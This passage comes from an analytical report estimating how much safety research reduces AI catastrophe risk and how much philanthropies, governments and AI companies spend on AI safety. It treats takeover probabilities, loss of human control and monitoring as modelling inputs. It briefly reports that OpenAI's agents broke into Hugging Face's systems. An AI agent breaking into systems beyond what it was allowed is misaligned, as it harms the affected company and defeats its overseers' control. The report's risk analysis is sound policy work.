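If the 20% probability from the 2023 project's concerned experts is spread evenly to 2100, the rescaled formula supports some spending only if a government gives those experts more than 80% of the weight and the sceptics the rest. If the 20% all falls within the next ten years, 12% of the weight is enough. A government would therefore learn more from asking each group when it expects the danger than from trying to settle which group is right overall.

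Harford doubts that exchanging such probabilities is a good way to start a serious conversation. He gives the example of a computer company that carefully forecast the demand for computing power but never considered that laptops and game consoles, rather than mainframes, might supply it. Setting a budget requires a probability, but the same 5% could come from engineered viruses or from AI systems that escape control, and spending might reduce one risk much more than the other.

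Experts who disagree about the risk may also disagree about how much spending would reduce it, so averaging the two estimates separately can give the wrong answer. Suppose one expert thinks the risk is 10% and that a programme would remove a hundredth of it, while another thinks the risk is 0.1% and that the programme would remove a fifth. The first expert expects the programme to lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points and the second expects 0.02, for an average of 0.06. Averaging the risks and the effects separately, and then multiplying, gives 0.53 points, which is nearly nine times as high. A government should therefore ask each expert how many percentage points the programme would take off the risk, and average those answers.

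## How much risk safety spending removes

Nobody has measured how much a dollar of safety spending lowers the risk of an AI catastrophe. Researchers cannot compare otherwise identical worlds with and without that spending. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, a review of estimation methods commissioned by the charity analysts SoGive, calls randomised trials "impossible" and natural experiments "unlikely", and recommends estimating intermediate outputs instead. A funder can count trained researchers or finished studies, for example, but still has to guess how much they reduce the risk.

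Economic models put an assumption where this measurement should be. In Jones's model, it consists of the mitigable share, φ, and the effectiveness of spending, ξ. To compare such assumptions, we can convert each into the cost of lowering the risk by 0.01 percentage points, which is worth about $340 billion to Americans at $10 million per life:

| Assumption | Cost of removing 0.01 percentage points |
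|---|---|
| Jones's baseline, first dollars spent | about $900 billion |
| Shulman and Thornley's $400 billion package, cautious effect | $40 billion |
| Jones's elasticity of 0.01, raising spending from $10 billion to $20 billion | about $14 billion |
| Shulman and Thornley's package, best guess | $8 billion |

The highest cost is more than 100 times the lowest. The reduction is too expensive only under Jones's baseline. None of the four figures is based on data about what safety work has achieved.

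Some researchers expect far larger effects. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) puts the chance of an AI takeover at 75% if almost nobody tries to prevent it, and at 7% if strong international cooperation allows ten years of heavy investment in safety. These are personal judgements. The second scenario also slows AI development, so the difference of 68 percentage points is not due to spending alone.

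### Dividing a lab's computing

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models in more detail how safety work affects risk. As in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, an AI company divides its computing among capability research, safety research and customers, usually 50%, 5% and 45%. The 18 months of development run from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all mental work. A catastrophe here means a permanent loss of human control.

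Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, which reduces all later danger:

monthly hazard = (danger from the current system + danger from advancing to a stronger one) × e^(−S)

Each month adds to the stock according to s, the share of computing that goes to safety:

monthly gain in S = 0.086 × (½ + ½ × √(s/5%))

When safety gets its usual 5% share of computing, the company learns enough from a month of work to remove 8.3% of all later hazard. Half of this learning comes from studying systems already in use and needs no dedicated computing. The other half depends on dedicated computing, with diminishing returns, so doubling the safety share to 10% speeds up total learning by only about a fifth, and devoting all computing to safety makes it 2.7 times as fast.

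The 0.086 comes from two figures in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for regulation that gives both only "for the sake of example". They are the 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed and a chance of about 40% if outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government limits it. Gan treats the 40% as the result of a 12-month pause at the start, with safety research continuing at its usual share.

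These estimates imply that safety research reduces the later hazard at a rate of 0.086 per month. A total hazard of H gives a 1 − e^(−H) probability of catastrophe, so H is 1.386 for the 75% probability without a pause and 0.511 for the 40% probability with one. Twelve extra months of learning multiply the later hazard by e^(−12 × 0.086), or 0.356, which lowers it from 1.386 to 0.493. The hazard during the pause adds 0.018, for a total of 0.511.

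This credits safety research with everything the proposed regulation would achieve. But assessors could also reduce risk by making a company withdraw a system that misbehaved or choose a safer design. Gan presents the results as consequences of the AI Futures Project's judgements, not as estimates.

With these assumptions, moving computing from customers to safety research early on lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. The company starts with more than a third of its computing in safety, leaving less than a sixth for customers, and reduces safety's share back to 5% by the time its systems are halfway to the final level of capability. Capability research keeps its 50% share throughout, so no advance is delayed. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, the same approach lowers it to 14%, and if it is 5%, to 2.6%. The total hazard falls by nearly half in all three cases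 because Gan assumes that safety research is equally productive in each.

Customers lose 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received during the 18 months, which is about 2.1 months' worth, or 0.37% of five years' services. Taking the computing at a steady rate would reduce that value by the same amount but leave a 58% chance of catastrophe. Early work is better because knowledge protects against everything that comes later, and because customers get less from each unit of computing while the systems are still weak.

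The company could also take the computing from capability research. At the steady rate, each unit taken from capability research reduces the hazard by 25% more than a unit taken from customers, because slower progress gives safety researchers more time. But customers then wait longer for better systems. For the same loss of services, allowing cuts to capability research lowers the chance of catastrophe by at most another 0.9 percentage points.

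### If safety research is less productive

Gan also varies the productivity of safety research while leaving the AI systems equally dangerous. The second column of results below uses a constant safety share of 14.5%:

| Productivity compared with the 0.086 above | Chance of catastrophe, 5% safety share | Chance of catastrophe, 14.5% safety share |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 51% | 31% |
| Same | 75% | 58% |
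| Half | 94% | 88% |
| A quarter | 98% | 97% |

The 5% column changes too, because the company's usual safety work also protects less when research is less productive.

Once the regulator has decided how much customers may lose, productivity has little effect on how the company should divide its computing. Across ten versions of how safety research might work, a division chosen in advance left the risk within 0.3 percentage points of the risk under the best constant division. Productivity does affect how much customers should give up, but Gan does not put a value on the risk removed, so the model cannot be used to determine whether they should give up 11.5% of services, or much more or less.

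In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan asks what a regulator could promise without knowing how productive safety research is. Suppose the regulator wants to keep the combined hazard from three companies below about 5% a month, and to delay no advance by more than a year so that a rival country doesn't overtake. Without any safety knowledge, the final system would be 57 times too dangerous, so research would have to halve the danger 5.8 times. Even with all computing devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months at the assumed productivity, or 17.2 months in total. Development can last at most 30 months, the usual 18 plus a year's delay. If safety research is less than 57% (17.2/30) as productive as assumed, no policy can meet both limits.

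A workable policy needs somewhat more, because the company also has to use computing for development. A policy that begins with a year of safety research keeps both promises if productivity is at least 69% of the assumed value, but customers lose 13% of five years' services. If the regulator could rule out productivity below the full assumed value, a shorter period of research would be enough and customers would lose 4.1%. In this model, better evidence about productivity could therefore save customers almost 9% of five years' services.

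### When waiting pays

Pausing development gives safety researchers time, but the current system remains dangerous in the meantime. For a short pause, Gan calculates the benefit per month as

knowledge gained per month × hazard still ahead − monthly hazard of the current system

At the start this is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or 0.117. A one-month pause would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 72%, if the company then continued on the same path. A pause that begins after about 16 months raises the risk, because the current system is already very dangerous and little of the danger lies ahead.

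Early systems pose so little danger in this scenario that an early pause would still have a very small benefit even if safety research were only a fiftieth as productive as assumed, provided the total risk was still 75%.

The AI Futures Project thinks extra time is worth more late in development, when the risk is higher and more capable AI systems can help with safety research. Gan tests this with a year-long pause in which the company moves its computing power from capabilities to safety research. If the findings of early safety research stay useful, pausing at once is best, even if safety research triples in productivity as AI improves. If half of those early findings also lose their value along the way, the best time to start is after about nine months, but waiting only lowers the chance of catastrophe to 27%, from 30% with an immediate pause. A larger rise in productivity would favour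 waiting more strongly, but nobody has measured how much productivity would rise.

### Can the field use more money?

A common objection to large budgets is that AI safety could not use the money. The field has only a few thousand people, and a few dozen grantmakers choose most donor-funded projects. Employing 3,000 people at $1 million each, including overheads, would cost $3 billion a year, about a hundredth of the 1% of GDP that Jones considers worth spending. New researchers need experienced people to train them, and nobody knows which lines of research will succeed. A sudden increase in funding might mostly raise salaries or pay for weak projects.

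There is a little evidence that the limit is not fixed. When the technical AI safety team at Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, tripled its staff, it made about three times as many grants, and one of its members judged that each dollar did about as much good as before. That judgment is a funder's opinion of its own work, and the sums were tiny compared with 1% of GDP.

Other kinds of safety spending depend less on trained researchers. The AI Futures Project points out that some safety research needs large amounts of computing. Monitoring AI systems while they run does too. Companies could also accept slower and more expensive products. The AI Futures Project gives the example of companies agreeing to use algorithms that are safer but ten times less efficient. There is practically no limit to how much computing and revenue companies could give up in this way.

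Security is another large expense. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a finding by the research organisation RAND that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop well-funded states from stealing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system. Much of that protection would be secure buildings, hardware and guards, which governments already know how to buy.

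Government testing could also use more money. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a proposal that would require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, to test every leading AI model before release. The Center could not block a release, and a company could release its model if the tests were not finished by a deadline. The institute concludes that the rule would be effective only if the Center had enough staff and tools to keep up with every release.

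The objection is a convincing argument against giving small research groups $100 billion next year, but a much weaker one against spending on computing, security and testing. Even when the money can be used, it doesn't necessarily reduce the risk. Better security makes an AI system harder to steal but no more likely to do what people intend, and a test that finds a danger achieves little if the company can release the system anyway.

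### Why the first dollars may buy the most

Returns fall if funders pay for the best work first, and Gan's model shows how quickly they can fall under its square-root assumption. The figures here are for computing taken from customers, mostly early on:

| Services customers lose over the 18 months | Chance of catastrophe | Percentage points removed per extra 1% of services |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | – |
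| 11.5% | 51% | 2.1 |
| 34.5% | 36% | 0.65 |
| 69.1% | 30% | 0.17 |

The last part of the sacrifice is only about a twelfth as effective as the first.

How fast returns fall can matter more for the best budget than what a very large programme would achieve. Suppose we somehow knew that $1 trillion of American spending over ten years would lower the risk of extinction by 0.02 percentage points. At $10 million per life, this is worth $680 billion, so the whole programme would cost more than it is worth. But the value of a smaller programme depends on the path between zero and $1 trillion. Returns might be even, with every dollar achieving the same, or they might follow a square root, so that quadrupling the budget only doubles the effect:

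| Total spending | Value of risk removed, even returns | Value of risk removed, square-root returns |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $7 billion | $68 billion |
| $40 billion | $27 billion | $136 billion |
| $116 billion | $79 billion | $232 billion |
| $250 billion | $170 billion | $340 billion |
| $1 trillion | $680 billion | $680 billion |

If every dollar removes the same amount of risk, each buys 68 cents' worth of safety, so the best budget is zero. If the risk removed grows with the square root of spending, the first $10 billion buys safety worth nearly seven times its cost. The best budget is then about $116 billion, or $12 billion a year, because each extra dollar beyond that buys less than a dollar's worth of safety.

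Returns could also start low and then rise. Protecting half of a company's data centres may do little against a state that can attack the other half, and testing a few models does not reduce the risk from the rest. A small trial of such work could fail even though a full programme would be worthwhile, so funders would have to compare the full programme with doing nothing.

### Safety work that speeds up AI

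Some safety research also makes AI more capable, which offsets part of its benefit. The AI Futures Project expects most research to be a mixture of safety and capabilities work. In its modelling, it assumes that giving safety 25% of computing would advance capabilities as much as giving capability research an extra 5%.

Gan uses the same five-to-one ratio and finds that, with a safety share of 14.5%, it raises the chance of catastrophe only slightly, from 58.1% to 58.7%. But Gan models a single company, whose development speeds up by only about 2%. A discovery that spread to every company could do more harm. To keep companies from passing off capability research as safety work, the AI Futures Project suggests making them publish the results of the safety computing they are required to provide. Rivals would then share the benefits, which would remove the incentive to cheat but also spread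 any advance in capabilities.

Gan's formula for a short pause gives a rough test for such research. If a safety project brings all later AI development forward by a month, everyone loses a month of other safety work. A project at the start of the 18 months therefore has to produce about as much safety knowledge as a month of ordinary research, or it will increase the risk.

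## What philanthropies and governments spend on AI safety

Philanthropies and governments spent somewhat more than half a billion dollars on AI safety in 2025 and are on course to spend two or three times as much in 2026. Both figures are rough, because funders count different things. Some include only research on controlling advanced AI, while others add policy work, training, computer security or protection against pandemics. Many funders also announce a grant in one year and pay it out over several.

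Spending on AI safety was very small until recently. The Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity, put the total for 2017 at about $9 million, and Ord estimated $10 million to $50 million for 2020. In 2023 the two largest funders were Open Philanthropy, which gave about $46 million, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gave about $30 million. These early figures cover work on catastrophic risks from advanced AI and leave out fairness, privacy, disinformation and the effects of AI on jobs. The total can depend heavily on which work is counted. A rough estimate for university research in that period is $220,000 a year if we count only academics connected with effective altruism, but up to $64 million if we include others whose work bears on safety.

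### Coefficient Giving

Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until 2025, is still by far the largest funder of AI safety. Most of its money comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $168 million to AI safety in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

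These sums cover technical research, security and "fieldbuilding", which means training people and helping new organisations start. They don't include biosecurity, although some biosecurity work would also protect people against a virus designed with AI. Coefficient committed $65 million to biosecurity in 2025 and more than $150 million in the first part of 2026.

Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion to all causes in 2025, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), and is on track to give $2 billion in 2026, according to Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. Much of this goes to global health and animal welfare, but AI safety's share has grown from about a third to about half.

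A commitment can also cover several years of spending. Coefficient's staff recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical safety group, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. Together these grants add $138 million to the 2026 total but pay for only about $58 million of work a year. If Coefficient's grantees spend half of each grant in the year they receive it and half in the next, they will spend about $676 million in 2026, not $1 billion. On the same assumption, they spent about $260 million in 2025. The 2026 estimate may still be too high, since organisations that received large grants in August would struggle to spend half the money by December.

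Coefficient is committing money early because it thinks very powerful AI may arrive within a few years and organisations need time to hire. Its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation that will work on making AI systems do what people intend. Coefficient says its own staff time is the main limit on how much good it can do, and believes there are more promising projects than people to work on them. This supports the view that the field cannot quickly absorb very large sums, although Coefficient has committed six times as much as it did two years earlier.

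### Other philanthropies

The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest compiled in 2026 for people seeking grants, lists the main funders and estimates what each will give this year:

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis for the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion | Its own forecast |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | Rise in its running total from January to June, doubled |
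| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | $250 million | Guess based on $130 million of grants so far and a $1 billion plan for all causes |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | Planned giving |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million | Middle of a planned $20–40 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | Estimate |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | $20 million | First round of grants |
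| Manifund | $6 million | $6 million | First half of the year, doubled |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | $4 million | Planned tenfold increase on $400,000 |
| Total | $541 million | $1.78 billion | |

The bulletin's 2025 figure for Coefficient is higher than Coefficient's own, probably because it includes every public grant from two funds, one of which covers global catastrophic risks in general.

Longview mostly advises wealthy donors, so its figure is money that other people gave on its recommendation. Its running total rose by $177 million in the first half of 2026, from $89 million to $266 million. The $350 million is a projection for the full year, based on the assumption that donors will keep giving at the same pace until December.

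The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, is the only big newcomer. Its term, "AI resilience", covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people as well as the safety of AI models, so only part of its $250 million would count as safety spending under Coefficient's definition. Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, also uses a broad definition, which includes the welfare of AI systems. Its planned $100 million may include some of its funding for work on animals and democracy.

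Some money appears in the table more than once. Coefficient has given money to BlueDot, which also makes grants. Lightcone Commons received its first funds partly from Moskovitz and from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who also pays for the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Two smaller funds that are not in the table raise the same problem. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund has raised $30 million over three years and makes some of its grants through Manifund. The Long-Term Future Fund gives about $3 million a year and has received much of its money from Coefficient. These funds are all small, so the double counting makes little difference to the total.

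Gifts that a charity saves for later are harder to count. In 2021 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, received a cryptocurrency donation worth $665 million, more than the table's total for 2025. Counting it all as 2021 spending would make the field appear to have shrunk since then. The table excludes the donation, so it also omits whatever the institute spends from it each year.

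Philanthropic funding for AI safety may grow substantially. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports a projection by Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, that AI wealth will add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public. Nobody has committed that sum, and it would be for all charitable causes. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that Anthropic has pledged 5% of its shares to charity and that its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity. These pledges are not limited to AI safety either.

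Stan worries that independent scrutiny of AI companies will come to depend on what those companies are worth. Redwood, for example, which helped investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, relies on grants from Coefficient. Coefficient's money still comes mostly from Facebook shares. If AI shares replaced them, a fall in AI stocks would cut the budgets of groups that scrutinize AI companies, and their donors would profit when those companies did well.

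### Why some published totals are much higher

Critics of the AI safety movement often cite larger figures, which add up many years of giving. Weiss-Blatt, the critic Lashkari quotes, estimated that Moskovitz, Tallinn and two other donors had put more than $1 billion into studying or reducing existential risk from AI (Fortune, 2025). David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, used Weiss-Blatt's research to argue that public distrust of AI was manufactured.

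In October 2026, Weiss-Blatt published a total of $2.879 billion. This is more than five times what the bulletin lists for 2025, but it combines past grants, transfers between organisations and future commitments rather than covering a single year. Counting transfers inflates a total even if every entry is correct. If a donor gives $10 million to a fund, and the fund passes it to a research group, adding the two grants gives $20 million, although the researchers have only $10 million to spend. The total may help in judging how much influence a few donors have, but dividing it by a number of years would not give an annual budget, because some of the money has not been paid.

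A report by the Bull Moose Project, an advocacy group, has similar problems. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* quotes a New York Post article on the report as saying that a network of donors around Coefficient had spent $5.9 billion and given $611 million to candidates, political groups and AI safety organisations. Pixel Envy calls the article deceptive. The $5.9 billion does not measure AI safety spending, because Coefficient has also spent heavily on health and animals, and the $611 million combines research grants with political donations.

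### Election spending

AI safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million on the 2026 US elections by mid-October, according to an analysis reported in *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026). That is about $24 million a year over the two-year election cycle. The money went to candidates of both parties who favour regulating AI. One of the groups, Guardrails Alliance, is backed by technology workers and had raised $11.7 million.

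Their main opponent is Leading the Future, a political fund backed by technology executives and investors. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that the fund started with more than $100 million but received no new donations in the third quarter of 2026. AI companies are also on both sides. According to the newsletter writer White, a group funded by Anthropic spent about $3.5 million in one New York primary supporting Alex Bores, who wants to regulate technology, and a group in the Leading the Future network spent $6.3 million trying to defeat him.

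The totals below leave out election spending because it doesn't pay for research or testing, and some of it only cancels out what the other side spends. It could still reduce AI risk if it leads to better laws.

### Governments

The UK's AI Security Institute tests the most powerful AI models and does its own research on their risks. Britain's science and technology department, DSIT (2025), set the institute's budget at £66 million for the financial year 2025/26 and planned £60 million for each of the next four years. DSIT says the later sums are enough to maintain current operations, but warns that actual spending may differ from its plans.

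In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million for the institute, or $161 million at the exchange rate in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. If the government spread this evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, the institute would have £100 million a year.

The same announcement included £165 million for protection against biological threats and £130 million for two cybersecurity projects. With the institute's £120 million, this makes £415 million, or about $557 million. The British government has therefore just promised either $161 million or $557 million for AI safety, depending on whether one counts defences against attacks that AI could make easier. There is a good case for counting defences against engineered viruses, but better disease surveillance would be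 worth having without AI, and most cyberattacks would not kill anyone.

OpenAI and Anthropic will also provide the new biosecurity laboratory with up to £200 million in credits for using their AI models. These credits are neither cash nor public money, and including them both here and in AI companies' spending would count them twice.

Double counting can happen within public budgets too. The institute has a £5 million fund that gives outside researchers up to £200,000 per project, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. Adding these grants to the institute's budget would count the same money twice. Public programmes can also contain private money. The US National Science Foundation's $20 million programme on AI safety for 2023 and 2024 included $5 million from Open Philanthropy.

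Governments spend far more on AI in general than on AI safety. The UK's main research funder has committed £1.6 billion to AI over four years (Greenberg), and the US government pledged $5 billion in July 2026 to boost the use of AI in science (Kovac 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). Neither is a safety programme, so including either would greatly overstate safety spending.

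In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation has a similar role to the British institute. In June 2026, a House committee approved a bill that would give the center a permanent basis in law and authorise funding for it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Congress would still have to pass a separate law to provide the money. The European Union's AI Office enforces rules on general-purpose AI but also promotes the use of AI in Europe, so only part of its budget would count as safety spending.

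### Annual totals

The low estimates below spread Coefficient's commitments over two years. The low estimates for 2026 also leave out the OpenAI Foundation and include only the $177 million that donors gave on Longview's advice by June. They are based on Macroscopic and Schmidt Sciences giving no more than in 2025, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund giving the bottom of its planned range. The high estimates use the bulletin's figures and the top of that range. All amounts are in millions of dollars.

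| Funder | 2025, low | 2025, high | 2026, low | 2026, high | Double counting and unspent money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 260 | 400 | 676 | 1,000 | High figures include money for later years |
| Other large philanthropies | 135 | 135 | 237 | 760 | High 2026 figure is mostly forecasts; Longview's donors may appear elsewhere |
| Small funds that pass on donations | 0 | 19 | 0 | 43 | Partly counted in the rows above |
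| UK AI Security Institute | 89 | 89 | 81 | 81 | Planned budgets for financial years starting in April; some goes to outside researchers |
| **Total** | **484** | **643** | **994** | **1,884** | Excludes the UK's extra $161 million, future gifts from AI wealth, and election spending |

The totals also exclude spending by the American and European offices, and university research funded from general science budgets. If each of the two offices spent as much on safety as the British institute, the total for 2026 would be about $1.2 billion to $2 billion.

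Philanthropy accounts for most of the money and nearly all of the growth. The British institute's share of the total falls from 14–18% in 2025 to 4–8% in 2026. Even if the two other government offices each spent as much as the institute, governments would provide at most about a fifth of the 2026 total. The field depends on a handful of donors, above all Coefficient, which provides more than half of the total in every column. Economists would expect governments to provide most of the funding for a public good.

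## What AI companies spend on safety

AI companies may spend as much on safety as all donors and governments combined, but outsiders can see very little of this spending. The most useful recent figure is Anthropic's estimate that safety work used about 6% of its research computing in one week of July 2026. This is a share of chip time rather than money, and it excludes staff.

### Anthropic's estimate

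Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* appeared on 17 September 2026, days after the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow down together. It covers how much AI research is now done by AI systems, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that Anthropic tracks computing power partly because it is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research.

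The 6% is a share of Anthropic's computing for AI research and development from 13 to 20 July, not of all the company's computing. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic considers the estimate conservative because it does not count as safety either work that makes models both safer and more capable or the computing that runs safety classifiers, the systems that check for misuse. Anthropic also warns that safety research usually needs less computing than training a leading model, so the 6% does not measure its whole safety effort.

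News reports disagree about what a second figure, 12%, measures. IT之家 describes it as safety's share of AI-driven research alone, while EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) describes it as AI-driven research's share of all research computing. Both give 6% as safety's share of research computing, so that is the better figure to use.

One week of data shows that safety-only work was a small part of Anthropic's research computing, but it can't show a trend. The share also depends on how much computing the company's other work uses. Suppose safety research uses 6 units of computing out of 100. If a large training run raises the total to 150, the same 6 units make up 4%, and if a run ends and the total drops to 60, they make up 10%.

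Anthropic also did the classifying itself. It plans to give independent evaluators access to its internal data so they can monitor figures like this one, and it expects the figures to change if companies agree to slow down.

### Converting the share into money

Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, and the filing gives its costs. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that figure for the first half of the year, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier. It includes the cost of serving customers, so estimating safety spending from it requires first guessing how much went to research.

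Research takes 55% of a company's computing in Gan's model, and 68% in an invented disclosure in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026). Neither figure describes Anthropic. Its revenue was 14 times that of a year earlier, so customers may have used most of its chips. The low estimate below therefore assumes that research took only a third of Anthropic's computing.

| Step | Low | High |
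|---|---|---|
| Computing and infrastructure, first half of 2026 | $8.9 billion | $8.9 billion |
| Whole of 2026 | $17.9 billion (second half the same) | $26.5 billion (second half nearly double) |
| Share that goes to research | 33% | 68% |
| Research computing | $6.0 billion | $18.0 billion |
| Safety's 6% of that | $0.36 billion | $1.1 billion |

The high estimate assumes that costs keep growing as fast as they did over the previous year. Both columns assume that one week in July is representative of the whole year and that a dollar of infrastructure cost buys the same amount of computing for every use. The low estimate is more than four times the budget of the UK's AI Security Institute, and the high estimate is slightly more than Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026.

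The 6% figure is for one company, so applying it to OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta would be a guess. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) proposes that all the leading companies regularly report how they divide their computing power among AI research, safety research and serving customers, and that outside auditors check the reports.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

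OpenAI made a much larger promise in July 2023, when it said it would devote, over four years, 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on how to control AI systems smarter than people. The team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike said the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and Fortune reported that it never received the promised amount.

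The pledge was also smaller than it sounded, because it was a share of the computing power OpenAI had in 2023. If a company's computing power triples every year, 20% of what it had in 2023 is less than 1% of what it has in 2026.

### Counting people and papers

Spending can also be estimated from staff numbers, which may suit safety research better than computing does because the research relies more on people. *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026), a Bloomberg column from March, roughly estimated that the people working on making AI safe "might fit on a single transatlantic flight". A large airliner holds about 300 passengers. At $1 million to $2 million each, including overheads, 300 people would cost $300 million to $600 million a year.

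Any count of a company's safety staff depends on which jobs are included. Researchers who study how to keep AI systems under human control clearly belong. But a company may also employ engineers who protect its models from theft, testers who look for dangerous abilities before a release, and moderators who deal with abusive users. Including all of them could easily double or triple the total, though the moderators do little to prevent a catastrophe.

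Anthropic's accounts do not show exactly how much the company spends on safety. Its personnel costs were $3.15 billion in the first half of 2026 (Franzen 2026, *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*), an annual rate of about $6.3 billion. Every 1% of that spent on safety staff would be $63 million a year. If safety's share of personnel costs matched its 6% share of research computing, spending on safety staff would be nearly $380 million a year, about the same as the low estimate for safety computing.

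The March count is already out of date. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that in November Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from work on making its models more capable to alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) and other safety-related work. If there were only about 300 safety staff in March, the move added about a third. Anthropic was already paying these employees, so it spends little more on salaries and mainly gives up the work they would otherwise have done.

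Outsiders can also count publications. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* collected 59 blog posts by OpenAI, 86 by Anthropic and 233 papers by Google DeepMind, and had an AI model judge from the titles whether each was about safety. Publication counts are a weak guide to spending. Companies have commercial reasons to keep their best capability research secret but few to hide safety research, so the counts probably overstate safety's share of the work. They also give a short paper the same weight as one that took millions of dollars of computing.

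### Product work that is also safety work

AI companies train their models to follow instructions, partly by having people or other AI systems rate the answers. This makes a model less likely to do something its users did not want. It also turns the model into an assistant that people will pay for, so a company would do most of this training even if it cared nothing about catastrophes. An accountant could count the cost of the training as safety spending, product development, or partly each.

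Dean and Larsen count computing as capability work if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even when it also improves safety. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would also rather count too much as capability work than too little. They think the boundary is too fuzzy for any definition to track exactly what makes AI more capable. They want a definition that regulators could use to slow AI down, and a company could escape a looser one by relabelling its research. A strict rule makes sense for that purpose, but using it to measure safety spending gives a figure near the bottom of the plausible range.

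Dean and Larsen's hypothetical company shows how much the definition of safety spending matters. It uses 64% of its computing for capability research, 4% for other research and 4% for classifiers that check for misuse. Most of the rest serves customers or sits idle. The last row below adds the assumption that an eighth of the capability research is training that also makes the model safer. The dollar figures use the lower of the two estimates of Anthropic's yearly computing bill, $17.9 billion.

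| What counts as safety | Share of all computing | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Research with little effect on capabilities | 4% | $0.7 billion |
| The same, plus misuse classifiers | 8% | $1.4 billion |
| The same, plus an eighth of capability research | 16% | $2.9 billion |

The total quadruples although the company does nothing differently. The first row may even be too high, because Westover and Sheffield's category of non-capabilities work includes some narrow product development as well as safety research.

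Which definition to use depends on the question. A forecaster who puts the risk of catastrophe at 5% presumably assumes that companies will keep training their models to follow instructions in order to sell them, so the 5% is the risk that remains after that training. If a government wants to know how much more to spend on reducing that 5%, counting ordinary product training as safety spending would make the shortfall look smaller without reducing the risk. The narrow definition is better for this purpose, though it should also include classifiers that guard against catastrophic misuse, such as using a model to help make a virus.

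Audits would not remove the problem. Dean and Larsen think strong auditing could keep the error in a company's reported figures to about 6%, even if the company tried to cheat. That is accurate enough to confirm a large slowdown, such as their example of a company cutting capability research from 66% of its computing to 20%. But if the error is 6% of all computing, it is larger than the safety budget in the table's first row.

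### Safety compared with total investment

AI companies spend amounts on safety that would be large for a charity or a small public agency but are small compared with what they spend on AI. Anthropic has signed one equipment lease that will cost about $125 billion over five years, according to Franzen's account of the filing. That is $25 billion a year, or 23 to 70 times the estimates of Anthropic's spending on safety computing in 2026. Mowshowitz (2026) calculates in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company's computing commitments total roughly $800 billion.

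Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. If those five used 68% of their computing for research, and 6% of that for safety research, matching Anthropic's share, their safety research would use at most about 2% of the world total.

The small share spent on safety mainly shows that the companies could afford to spend far more. Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand, by Mowshowitz's count, enough to cover even a tenfold increase in its safety computing for several years. The share is not necessarily too small, though, because leasing twice as many chips does not double the amount of risk that a company's next dollar of safety spending would remove.

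### Delay as a form of spending

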